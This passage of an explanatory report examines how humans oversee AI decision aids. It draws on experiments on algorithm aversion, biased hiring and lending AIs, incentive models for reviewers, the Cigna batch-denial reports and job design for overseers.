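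This may also explain why feedback helped the students and not the doctors. The students learned whether the model had been right on each question, but a doctor could not tell from one patient's recovery whether the label was correct. DHInsights calls the doctors' mistake "professional laziness". That seems unfair, because working out a treatment's effect from a series of cases is hard even for people who try. Lay people had made similar errors in an earlier study by the same team.

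### Rejecting a machine that is right

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues introduced the term in 2015. In their experiments, people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake.

Aversion to a good system can waste much of its benefit. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* draws on a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey on why highly reliable decision aids often lead to suboptimal results. The earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found the same shortfall when the AI performed better than the person.

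In-Mind suggests several reasons why people keep correcting such an aid. People responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, and accepting every answer feels like rubber-stamping. They also underestimate how accurate the system is, even when they have seen the figures, and they accept the same advice more readily from a person than from a machine. The last reason does not always hold. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, language models persuaded students 83 percent of the time and human advisors only 65 percent. This may be because people trust a fluent chatbot more than an alarm or a score.

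*Leaving money on the table* (2025) measured how much people lose by underusing an aid. Its 127 participants performed a detection task with and without the aid, and the researchers compared their results with those that the best possible use of the aid would have produced. People fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. They should have relied on the aid most in these conditions, but they had not increased their reliance enough.

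Reliable machines can make people trust them too much or too little, depending on the situation. Complacency develops when people have other work to do and can let the machine run unchecked. Disuse appears in experiments where people judge every case and then decide how much weight to give the machine's answer. A busy radiologist might skip the second look at scans the tool marked clear, then later in the same shift overrule a correct flag on a scan she has studied closely.

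### How curing one error can worsen the other

Signal detection theory shows why there is no single right amount of trust. Suppose an overseer adds up her own evidence and the tool's, and counts the tool's evidence w times as heavily as her own. If their errors are independent and both kinds of evidence have the same spread, the sensitivity of the joint judgement is

d′(joint) = (d′(overseer) + w × d′(tool)) / √(1 + w²)

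The best weight is the tool's sensitivity divided by the overseer's. The table gives the joint sensitivity for an overseer with a d′ of 1 and three tools.

| Tool's d′ | Better of the two alone | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.06 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.34 | 1.41 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 2.24 | 2.83 | 3.16 |

If a course on AI errors lowered the weight an overseer gives an AI tool from 3 to 1, her joint sensitivity with the weakest tool would rise from 0.79, which is worse than working alone, to 1.06. With the strongest tool, it would fall from 3.16 to 2.83, and the hospital would then do better to use the tool without her. A campaign to build trust in AI would have the reverse effects.

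*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) reaches similar conclusions about aids that give only a yes-or-no signal. Small shifts in a person's trust in the aid can make the two together perform much worse than the better of them would alone, but this danger largely disappears when they are about equally good.

An overseer can escape the trade-off by trusting the tool more in some cases than in others. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) argues that a person and an aid together can outperform either one alone only if the person can tell good advice from bad. In its analysis, even a moderate ability to do so improved the results enough to make evaluating the advice worthwhile. Schoeffer (2025) distinguishes how much people rely on AI from how good their decisions are. A warning that makes an overseer reverse more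 outputs reduces her reliance on the AI but does not necessarily improve her decisions.

### Planted errors

An organisation can occasionally show overseers an output it knows is wrong, then tell them straight afterwards whether they caught it. Airport security software does something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. These planted errors give overseers feedback on individual cases and a reason to keep checking, and they let the organisation measure how often overseers catch them.

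The evidence for them is encouraging but mostly indirect. Students in Jones and colleagues' experiments adjusted their trust when they learned the right answers, and Bahner and colleagues' students handled their first real failure better after practising with failures. Both studies were short, and the students in the first got feedback on every question. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands measured how often people refused them, not whether seeing them made people more careful later.

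Suppose a hospital adds one altered result for every 50 scans read by a tool like Stockholm's best. Wrong results then rise from 1.4 to about 3.4 percent of those the radiologist sees. If she catches 84 of the first 100 planted errors, the hospital can estimate that she catches roughly 75 to 90 percent of such errors. But she may come to think the tool is worse than it is and start overruling correct results. Revealing each planted error right after she has judged that result should reduce this risk, and the hospital can check this by tracking her false alarms.

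The planted errors also have to resemble the tool's real ones. If they look artificial, the radiologist may learn to spot only the planted errors. As in training, they should include both missed bleeds and false flags. The software must also restore the correct result before another doctor can act on the altered one.

### Breaks, rotation and active tasks

Breaks are a sensible response to tiredness and declining vigilance, but they would probably not have prevented the Tempe crash, which happened 39 minutes after the car reached a public road. Uber's rules at the time required a break after at most four and a half hours of driving. The company later limited driving to four hours a shift, with a break after two. If vigilance declines within half an hour, even the newer schedule allows long periods of poor monitoring.

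Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks and rotation between tasks. Rotation suits work made up of separate cases, such as reading scans, because a new radiologist can start with the next patient. But someone who takes over monitoring a running process, or an AI agent halfway through its work, must first find out what it has been doing, so frequent changes could create new gaps in supervision.

Active tasks address complacency more directly. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reports that occasionally handing control back to the operator can prevent complacency, and describes this finding as well established by experiments. However, the Polish colonoscopy study suggests that regular unaided work may not be enough.

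The task also has to keep the person's attention on whatever could go wrong. Uber's operators had an active task, recording events on a tablet, but it gave them a reason to look away from the road. After the crash, Uber went back to using two operators and made the second mainly responsible for the tablet.

Uber also installed a camera that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds, and sends a report to a supervisor. If such a camera had chimed after three seconds in Tempe, it would have sounded about seven times in the last three minutes before the crash, but the final chime would have left the operator only about a second to start braking. The reports might have helped more, because supervisors could have learned of her habit of looking away on an earlier trip. Such a camera would be less useful for a radiologist, who can look at a scan while thinking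 about something else.

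## Overseers' motives, incentives and prejudices

Sterz and colleagues' condition of fitting intentions requires an overseer to want to prevent the harm she sees and to give due weight to everyone else's interests. A capable and attentive person can lack either. A camera can check whether an overseer is looking at the road, but not whether she wants to prevent harm.

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to recommend which loan applications to approve, and a loan officer reviews its recommendations. An indifferent officer notices that a refusal looks wrong but lets it stand because correcting it is a nuisance. A loyal officer wants to reduce risk, but mainly the bank's risk of losing money, so she corrects doubtful approvals but not doubtful refusals. An officer who earns a bonus for each closed file may care about the applicants and still skip the checks, because closing fewer files earns her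 less. A prejudiced officer reviews some applicants' files carefully but not others'.

People may not know they are prejudiced, so prejudice does not always count as a bad intention. An officer who sincerely wants to be fair, but takes a foreign name as a sign of unreliability, holds a false belief and so lacks epistemic access. Figures on her past decisions might help her, but they would help less with an officer who knowingly prefers applicants of her own nationality.

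### An experiment with recruiters and bankers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how overseers' preferences combine with those of an AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes, as a stand-in for doing a job. Each also received a loan of 100 units (€4.30), which grew to 300, and decided how much to repay.

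The researchers then trained AI models to predict which applicants would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Finally, 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these, 460 worked without AI, 474 saw the fair AI's grades and 477 saw the generic AI's. Recruiters chose whom to hire and bankers chose whom to lend to, and their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

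Professionals followed the two AIs equally often, but neither very often. Even when an AI's recommendation was strongest, they chose the recommended applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Following the AI in one decision out of ten and tossing a coin for the rest would have produced the same rate. The table shows what they lost by not following the AIs more often.

| Average result | Chosen without AI | Chosen with generic AI | Generic AI's own picks | Chosen with fair AI | Fair AI's own picks |
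|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Hiring (correct sums) | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Lending (units repaid) | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 | 107.2 | 114.9 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than picking applicants at random, and having an AI did not improve their choices. The AIs' advantage may be overstated, though, because the researchers trained them on the same 528 applicants and kept no separate test set.

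### How the AIs changed discrimination

Without AI, the professionals favoured women, although 51 percent had said beforehand that they preferred men. This bias against men disappeared with the fair AI and, according to the conference paper, turned into a bias against women with the generic AI. The team's longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), gives more cautious detailed results. Both AIs reduced the bias against men, but the generic AI produced a clear bias against women only among male professionals. In both accounts, the generic AI moved choices towards men, but how far it disadvantaged women overall is less certain.

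The generic AI also made overseers less likely to choose Italian applicants. The fair AI did not correct the existing nationality bias, which came from German professionals. They favoured German applicants with or without its help. A fair AI leaves nationality out of its grades, but the overseer can still see each applicant's nationality on the screen.

The professionals' own preferences mattered to about the same extent in all three conditions. Those who had said they preferred women chose more women, and neither AI consistently strengthened or weakened this link. Gaudeul and colleagues had wanted to rule out the danger that a prejudiced person could use a fair AI's grades as an accurate baseline and then adjust them in favour of the preferred group, and they found no sign of this.

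People who used the generic AI rated it no less fair than users of the fair AI rated theirs, despite the explicit warning. People who said they had relied on the AI also did not follow it more than others did. An employer could therefore learn very little by asking its overseers whether a system is fair or how much they rely on it.

### Loyalty to the employer

The researchers then interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment. These professionals saw their role as representing their employer, and they put its interests first when those conflicted with their own view of fairness. One German banker asked whose perspective the decision should take and answered, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted their company's strategy.

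Most interviewees did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination, although 71 percent of the professionals in the main experiment said their company had a diversity policy. Interviewees also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common these attitudes are, but their answers suggest why legal protection for overseers may have a limited effect. According to Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), the EDPS wants operators to be able to act independently "without fear of repercussions". This protects a loan officer who wants to object, but it doesn't change the behaviour of one who thinks objecting is not her job. If an employer made fair outcomes one of its stated goals, the same loyalty might lead overseers to pursue them.

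### Limits of a stylised task

The experiment's task, adding up numbers for five minutes, was not much like a real job. The professionals found the set-up relevant to real situations, but they criticised the choice of traits and the weight each one received. They thought that an applicant's income mattered little for hiring and that education mattered little for lending. They wanted to see a résumé or talk to the applicant, because they believed they were better than an AI at judging a person's circumstances, but in the experiment they could do neither. The "interview score" came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence that the AI had already graded.

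The stakes were also small. A recruiter who always followed the generic AI could have expected to earn only about 84 cents more. The participants never learned how their chosen applicants had done, so they could not find out that the AI was better than they were. The small stakes and lack of feedback could explain why they followed the AIs so rarely. If so, a biased AI could have much more influence in a workplace where people trust it.

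### People who follow biased hiring recommendations

Another experiment found far more deference. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations with simulated AIs that preferred candidates of certain races. A typical set of five candidates included two white men, two Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and one unqualified candidate, whose presence helped to hide the purpose of the study (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025).

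HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that people chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI was moderately biased, they followed its preference, whichever group it favoured. When it was severely biased, they chose its preferred candidates about 90 percent of the time. Their own prejudice cannot be the main explanation for these choices, because they followed the AI's bias in both directions and showed no bias on average without AI.

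Wilson and colleagues found that in some circumstances the AI's bias affected even people who considered its recommendations low in quality or unimportant. This matters because in one survey 80 percent of organisations with AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review.

The gap between 55 and 90 percent probably reflects how many other reasons people had to choose one candidate over another. The applicants in the Joint Research Centre's pairs differed in up to six traits, and the professionals had just stated which traits they cared about. In the résumé experiment, the researchers controlled the quality of the résumés, so people had few other reasons to prefer one qualified candidate, and the AI's recommendation could decide the choice. Real shortlists often contain several candidates of similar quality, so a biased AI could have the most influence on these close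 decisions.

Evidence from a working recruitment platform is more favourable to human judgement. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares recruiters who searched a database of CVs themselves with an AI that matched candidates to jobs. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more deliberation led to fairer lists. But recruiters who search a database choose whom to consider, while an overseer starts from the AI's selection. Recruiters can contribute to fairness, but the résumé experiment shows that they can easily stop doing so once they see a recommendation.

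### Accepting advice selectively

Overseers may also accept an AI's advice when it fits what they already believe and question it when it does not. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this selective adherence. Gaudeul and colleagues cite their work and a 2023 study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in which public officials trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement. Biased advice can make an overseer's existing prejudice look like an objective finding.

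Selective checking can produce discrimination even when the AI treats everyone alike. Suppose an AI wrongly refuses ten loan applicants from each of two equally creditworthy groups. The loan officer expects people in the second group to default. Refusals in the first group surprise her, so she looks into them and corrects eight. Refusals in the second group seem right to her, so she corrects only two, leaving eight people wrongly refused compared with two in the first group. Every override she made was correct, so a manager who reviewed only her overrides would find nothing wrong.

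Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants behaved selectively, following the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. But this pattern can arise without selective acceptance. For example, without AI, recruiters who prefer men might choose men 55 percent of the time, and recruiters who prefer women might choose men 45 percent of the time. If an AI that favours men raises both rates by five percentage points, to 60 and 50 percent, the first group agrees with the AI more often, although the AI has influenced both groups equally.

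To show selective acceptance, an experiment has to find that advice moves people further when they already agree with it. The Joint Research Centre's results are mixed. People's stated preferences had about the same effect with and without AI, which suggests that the AI's influence did not depend on those preferences. But the AI that favoured men influenced male professionals more than female ones. For nationality, the longer report contradicts itself, stating in one place that the generic AI influenced Italian professionals more and in another that it influenced Germans more.

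### Harsh grades from a machine

The experiment with Greek teachers shows another kind of selectivity. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label made a significant difference only when the proposed grade was too low, when it widened the "grading fairness gap" by 22 percent. This gap is the distance from the correct grade, not a difference between groups of students, so the result is not evidence of discrimination.

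The teachers seem to have cared about fairness. On average, they were slightly against letting an AI grade students. Three quarters of the written comments that expressed reservations raised moral concerns, such as an AI's inability to take a student's illness or family situation into account. Yet teachers still changed harsh AI grades less. This extra deference was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, though some of the group differences are uncertain.

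Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers' belief that a strict AI was competent. Their evidence for this is weak. The teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own grade, so they may have been justifying that grade. The paper also reports that teachers considered the AI less able than the human colleague in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation. Whatever the reason, an overseer who more readily accepts harsh decisions from a machine will leave uncorrected more errors that harm the people being judged than errors that favour them.

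Choosing sceptical overseers may help somewhat. *Bias in the loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how 2,784 people responded to an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. People who were sceptical of AI detected more errors and were more accurate, while those who favoured automation relied on the suggestions too much. But the résumé experiment showed that an AI can influence people's decisions even when they have a low opinion of it.

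### When accepting the AI's answer pays

Even an overseer with no prejudice may accept an answer that she could improve on, simply because checking takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe her choice with a simple model. She gains γ from a right decision and loses β from a wrong one. Deciding the case herself costs her λ in time and effort. If the AI is right with probability P(AI) and she is right with probability P(human), her average payoffs are

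accept: P(AI) × γ − (1 − P(AI)) × β

decide herself: P(human) × γ − (1 − P(human)) × β − λ

Accepting is therefore at least as good for her whenever

P(AI) ≥ P(human) − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose a loan officer would be right on 80 percent of a certain type of case and the AI on 70 percent. She gains €2 from a right decision, loses €3 from a wrong one, and values the effort of a check at €1. A right decision leaves her €5 better off than a wrong one, so a check is worth the effort only if it raises her chance of being right by more than 20 percentage points. She therefore does better by accepting any AI answer that is at least 60 percent likely to be right. Deciding these cases herself would gain her an average of only 50 cents more per case than accepting the AI's answer, for €1 of effort.

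The model can also represent the motives described earlier if β includes how much the overseer minds harming the applicant. If a wrong decision about an applicant she cares about feels like a loss of €18, the last term falls to 1/20, the threshold rises to 75 percent, and she decides the case herself. For an applicant whose interests she ignores, β is still €3 and she accepts the AI's answer. She could therefore treat the two applicants differently without intending to refuse anyone unfairly, by choosing which cases are worth her effort.

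### Paying for independent answers

An employer could compensate the overseer for her effort. In the model, a bonus of λ / P(human) for each right answer she reaches on her own removes her reason to accept a worse answer from the AI. For the loan officer, the bonus would be €1.25.

Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could accept the answer or choose one themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus a flat bonus of 3 pence if they had chosen the answer themselves. A third also earned 3 pence, plus a bonus of 6 pence for their own right answers, but only on images where the AI's confidence was low. Participants in each group could earn at most £1.80.

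| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| AI's answer accepted directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on images where people beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy on images where the AI beat people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people rely on the AI much less, but this hardly changed their overall accuracy. Many people in the flat-bonus group chose to answer an image themselves and then entered the AI's answer anyway, at a rate of 45 percent compared with 17 percent in the group without a bonus. Some must have actually agreed with the AI, but participants also described doing it for the money. If an employer rewards workers for visibly making their own decisions, they may therefore only appear to do so.

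The targeted bonus looks better, especially on images that people classify better than the AI, but the gain was 0.09 standard deviations overall and 0.25 on those images. With 60 people per group, differences this small would ordinarily be within the range of chance. The paper reports them as highly significant, probably because of how its analysis weighted the participants. The targeted bonus also increased mental effort and slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives about 15 right answers per person, compared with 16 with no bonus and 17 with the flat bonus.

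The risk of losing pay can also be an incentive for accuracy. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) told participants how large a bonus they could earn and reduced it for every wrong answer. This pressure improved participants' decisions when an AI gave them a second opinion.

Pay cannot correct every kind of mistake. Holstein and colleagues cite research showing that performance pay improves work only where more effort leads to better results. In a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people put in less effort when the AI was confident, yet still gave its predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated the accuracy of their own judgement. A bonus for accuracy might make such people work harder, but they would still not know that the AI's predictions were more accurate than their own judgement.

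### Paying for errors found

Paying overseers a bonus for each error they find becomes expensive when errors are rare. Suppose a check takes two minutes of an overseer's time, worth €2 at €60 an hour, and she catches 84 percent of the errors she checks for. If 10 percent of the outputs are wrong, a bonus of about €24 per error makes checking worth her while. At the 1.4 percent error rate of the best tool in Stockholm, the bonus has to be about €170. If the hospital also planted one wrong result for every 50 scans and paid the bonus for those too, €70 would be enough.

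Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes what researchers call a human-AI contracting paradox, in which the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. A rational manager might therefore limit the use of AI, forgo human checks and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

Paying only for errors found also gives the overseer a reason to flag everything. The employer can deduct money for false alarms, but then the ratio of the bonus to the deduction determines how strict she is. In the earlier example of 20 errors in 1,000 outputs, suppose the overseer has a d′ of 2. If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, she should use a low criterion, which would catch about 18 of the errors. If the bonus is only ten times the deduction, she earns most by using a stricter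 criterion, which would catch fewer than 12.

Overseers may be less willing to flag errors if doing so creates more work for them, even when it doesn't affect their pay. When Beck and colleagues required people to correct the errors they had flagged, engagement fell. An overseer who has to rewrite every report she rejects has a similar reason to find fewer faults.

### Paying for speed

Overseers who are paid per case lose income with every extra minute they spend checking. A radiologist who earns €10 per report and finishes one every five minutes gives up €4 if she takes two minutes for a second look. In Holstein and colleagues' model, this loss raises λ, so she accepts more of the AI's answers even if she is better at the task than the AI. The experiments varied bonuses for correct or independent answers, not for speed, so they give only indirect evidence of this effect. Australia's Robodebt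 scheme, where targets rewarded volume, fits the model, though its staff also faced other pressures.

Paying for accuracy instead does not necessarily protect the people affected, because the employer decides what counts as accurate. The recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment earned more if their chosen applicants performed well, and the generic AI's picks performed best. Their pay therefore gave them a reason to follow that AI, even though it discriminated. An employer that wants fair decisions would have to measure fairness separately, for example by comparing decisions for men and women after human review. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment did not test this, and the loyal banker might also need a reason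 to act on the data.

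## Workload, time pressure, conflicting roles and accountability

An overseer who wants to prevent harm also needs a job that lets her do it. Her employer decides how many cases she gets in a day, what else she is responsible for, and which of her decisions she has to explain. These choices can undermine different conditions for effective oversight, so the resulting problems need different remedies.

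### How many seconds a case gets

Time pressure mainly reduces epistemic access. The average time an overseer has for each case is easy to calculate:

seconds per case = hours of review × 3,600 / number of cases

For seven hours of review a day, this gives:

| Cases a day | Average time per case |
|:---:|:---:|
| 50 | 504 s |
| 200 | 126 s |
| 750 | 34 s |
| 3,000 | 8 s |

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewers with the best display took a median of 33 seconds per action. At that pace, 750 cases a day would take an overseer almost seven hours without a break. A higher quota can therefore cancel the benefit of a better display.

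The average time per case matters less if the overseer can divide her time unevenly. With 200 cases in a seven-hour day, she could spend ten minutes on each of the ten hardest and still have 101 seconds for each of the others. An employer can also set the caseload by how long a proper check takes. If it takes two minutes, one person can do at most 210 a day.

### Denials in 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, signed claim denials in batches without opening the patients' files, according to former employees. One former employee said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Cigna's software had picked out these claims because the patient's diagnosis was not among those Cigna lists as justifying the test or procedure. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer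 rejects it on medical grounds.

Internal records showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, which is two months' full-time work for about 90 doctors. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February, roughly 3,000 per working day. Even if she had done nothing else, she would have had about eight seconds for each.

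Cigna called the reporting a gross mischaracterisation. It says the process covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that patients have already had the treatment, and that it pays 94 percent of the claims automatically. Doctors can resubmit a refused claim with another diagnosis code, or appeal. Cigna also says the software only matches codes and uses no AI, and that medical directors do review the mismatches and have no incentive to deny claims.

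Some mismatches may need little medical judgement, and automatic payment does not harm patients. But the 94 percent figure covers claims that no doctor had to see, so it is not evidence that doctors reviewed the rest carefully. Appeals would correct few mistakes if, as one Cigna document estimated, only 5 percent of people appealed.

More time would not have corrected every mistake either. ProPublica reports that Cigna refused to cover a patient's $350 vitamin D test, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor reviewed his appeal and upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer then found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

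Patients have sued Cigna, whose plan promises a decision by a medical director. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a judge of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California held that the plan does not allow an algorithm to decide while a director merely "pushes the button". The judge added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm. The court had to take the patients' allegations as true at that stage, and it dismissed some of their other claims. The parties were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

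### Does a heavier workload increase reliance on software?

An experiment on prescribing gives little support to the view of Stone, Jessup and colleagues (2022) that automation bias is most likely under high workload and in complex, time-critical situations. One might expect busy people to accept the software's answer more often, because that is usually the quickest way to finish a case.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system that gave correct alerts, incorrect alerts or none. With incorrect alerts, students missed 33.3 percent more prescribing errors than with no alerts in simple tasks, 24.5 percent more in simple tasks with interruptions, and 26.7 percent more in complex tasks. They also accepted false alerts most often in the simple, uninterrupted tasks (65.8 percent, compared with 53.5 and 51.7 percent in the others).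 Easier tasks therefore did not protect students from these errors, but time pressure could still have a separate effect, because a deadline differs from interruptions and complexity.

Removing a deadline does not necessarily help, as Cecil and colleagues' hiring experiment showed. An overseer needs enough time to check, but also a reason to use that time and evidence worth checking.

Employers may also overestimate how much time and attention automation frees. Skitka, in *Automation*, had 80 students steer a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced most events and gave instructions for responding. They got about 89 out of 100 responses right overall, compared with 84 for the other half. But they missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid did not announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18. Students with the aid also steered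 no better and found the work just as hard. A manager who raises a quota because software now does part of the job may be relying on spare capacity that the overseer does not have.

### Five characteristics of a motivating job

Overseers also need work that holds their interest. Sterz and colleagues link good job design to epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They refer to the job characteristics model that psychologists Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham developed in the 1970s, which identifies five characteristics that make work motivating and satisfying.

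| Characteristic | Meaning | In a job that consists only of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | The work draws on different abilities | The overseer repeats the same comparison |
| Task identity | She completes a whole piece of work | The AI does the work and she sees only its output |
| Significance | The work matters to other people | It can matter a great deal, but she rarely sees a case where it did |
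| Autonomy | She decides how and when to do it | The system sets the order and the pace |
| Feedback | The work itself shows how well she is doing | A missed error looks the same as a correct output |

Hackman and Oldham combined ratings of the five, on a scale from one to seven, into a score:

motivating potential = (variety + identity + significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

Suppose a radiologist who reads scans herself rates her job 5, 6 and 7 on the first three characteristics, 5 for autonomy and 4 for feedback. The first three ratings average 6, so her score is 6 × 5 × 4 = 120. A colleague who only monitors an AI might rate hers 2, 1, 6, 2 and 1, in the same order, for a score of 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. Raising variety from 2 to 5 would increase that score only to 8, but raising feedback from 1 to 4 would increase it to 24. The ratings are invented and the multiplication is a modelling choice,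 but the example suggests that an employer should start by telling overseers how well they are doing.

A badly designed job can do more than bore overseers. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers may stop trying to stay informed, or deliberately override outputs to feel needed. A manager who counted only overrides would mistake the second reaction for vigilance.

### What overseers asked for in the 2025 workshops

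*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* examined what overseeing AI feels like, through workshops with four groups of three people aged 20 to 32. Two groups were computer science students and two were psychology researchers, and all had grading experience. They had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an OpenAI model had graded, or about 15 seconds per answer.

Most participants started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found this inefficient, and several said they felt frustrated, bored or useless. Some blamed the format, because the pages looked like the exams they were used to grading. Participants preferred to focus on cases where a person seemed most useful, such as unusual answers, scores of zero or full marks, and students just below the pass mark.

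The goal a participant chose also affected how the work felt. One participant looked for undeserved points and felt bad about taking them away. Another tried to save students from failing because of the AI's mistakes and had a more positive experience than the rest of the group. But an overseer who looks only for mistakes that lower scores will leave those that raise them uncorrected, and in a competitive exam these can deprive another student of a place.

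In a second session, the groups made paper models of an interface. They wanted to understand their role and the AI, make a meaningful contribution, and have contact with others. The researchers combined these wishes with SMART, a newer model of work design, to produce 12 points for designers to consider.

| Type of characteristic | What designers should consider | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
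| Stimulating | Varied skills, a meaningful contribution | A separate area for borderline cases |
| Mastery | Understanding the AI, understanding the role, feedback | The AI's average certainty for each exercise |
| Autonomous | Choice of when and how to review | Saving a test for later, sorting by different criteria |
| Relational | Contact with other overseers, the people affected and the AI | A "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers |
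| Tolerable | Manageable demands, a clear division of work between person and AI | Asking the AI to regrade an answer instead of correcting it |

Some of these ideas conflict with other needs of oversight. Two groups left out the "accept" button for individual tests so that users would not feel obliged to regrade each one. This removes a formality, but also the record of which outputs someone looked at. An overseer who can only ask the AI to regrade an answer has less causal power than one who can change the mark. Participants also wanted a friendly AI colleague, and one group drew a dancing penguin. The researchers warn that human-like features may increase bias and over-reliance.

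The workshops show what 12 young people wanted after a short trial. The researchers did not test whether the new designs helped people find more errors, or whether they would still like the designs after months of work. The clearest lesson is that an employer that gives people a stack of outputs and tells them to "oversee" the AI should expect many of them to redo its work until they run out of time.

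### The recruiter with two tasks

Sterz and colleagues describe a recruiter who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also guard against unfairness in the AI that ranks them. Suppose she has ten interview slots and two weeks to fill the post, and she suspects that the AI ranks people with career breaks too low. To correct this, she would have to invite some candidates from below the AI's top ten, and either drop people the AI prefers or hold extra interviews and miss the deadline.

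The conflict affects her intentions and would exist even if her pay did not depend on speed. If her manager judges the shortlist by the AI's scores, every correction will also make her work look worse, because those scores contain the error she is supposed to find. She may then decide that the career breaks probably justify the low scores after all.

Cigna's doctors may have faced a similar conflict. According to ProPublica, they received monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared cases. Even if Cigna is right that they had no incentive to deny claims, they could see from the scorecards that the company tracked their speed. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that productivity targets and lack of time encourage routine acceptance instead of scrutiny.

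The most direct remedy is to give the fairness check to someone who does not have to fill the post. An employer that cannot afford this could reserve two of the ten interview slots for candidates whom the AI ranked low but the recruiter considers promising. Inviting them would then be part of her task, and the interviews would provide some evidence of whether the AI underrates such candidates. The deadline has to allow time for these interviews, or she will have a reason to fill the two slots with whoever is easiest to reject.

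The workshop participants had a milder version of the problem. They were supposed to supervise the grading but felt personally responsible for every mark, and some were willing to finish the checks in their free time. An employer could easily mistake this willingness for dedication when the job is too big for the allotted hours.

### When having to explain a decision helps

Having to explain her decisions can make an overseer more careful, as Sterz and colleagues suggest. (How an organisation assigns blame after a failure is a separate matter.)

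The best-known experiment on accountability in work with automation is reported in *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000). In a simulated flight task, participants who were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events that the automated aid had failed to report, and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Wilkins, in a thesis on the same subject, cites the experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance.

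*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* found a similar benefit with a poor aid. In a simulated combat task, 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among accountable students.

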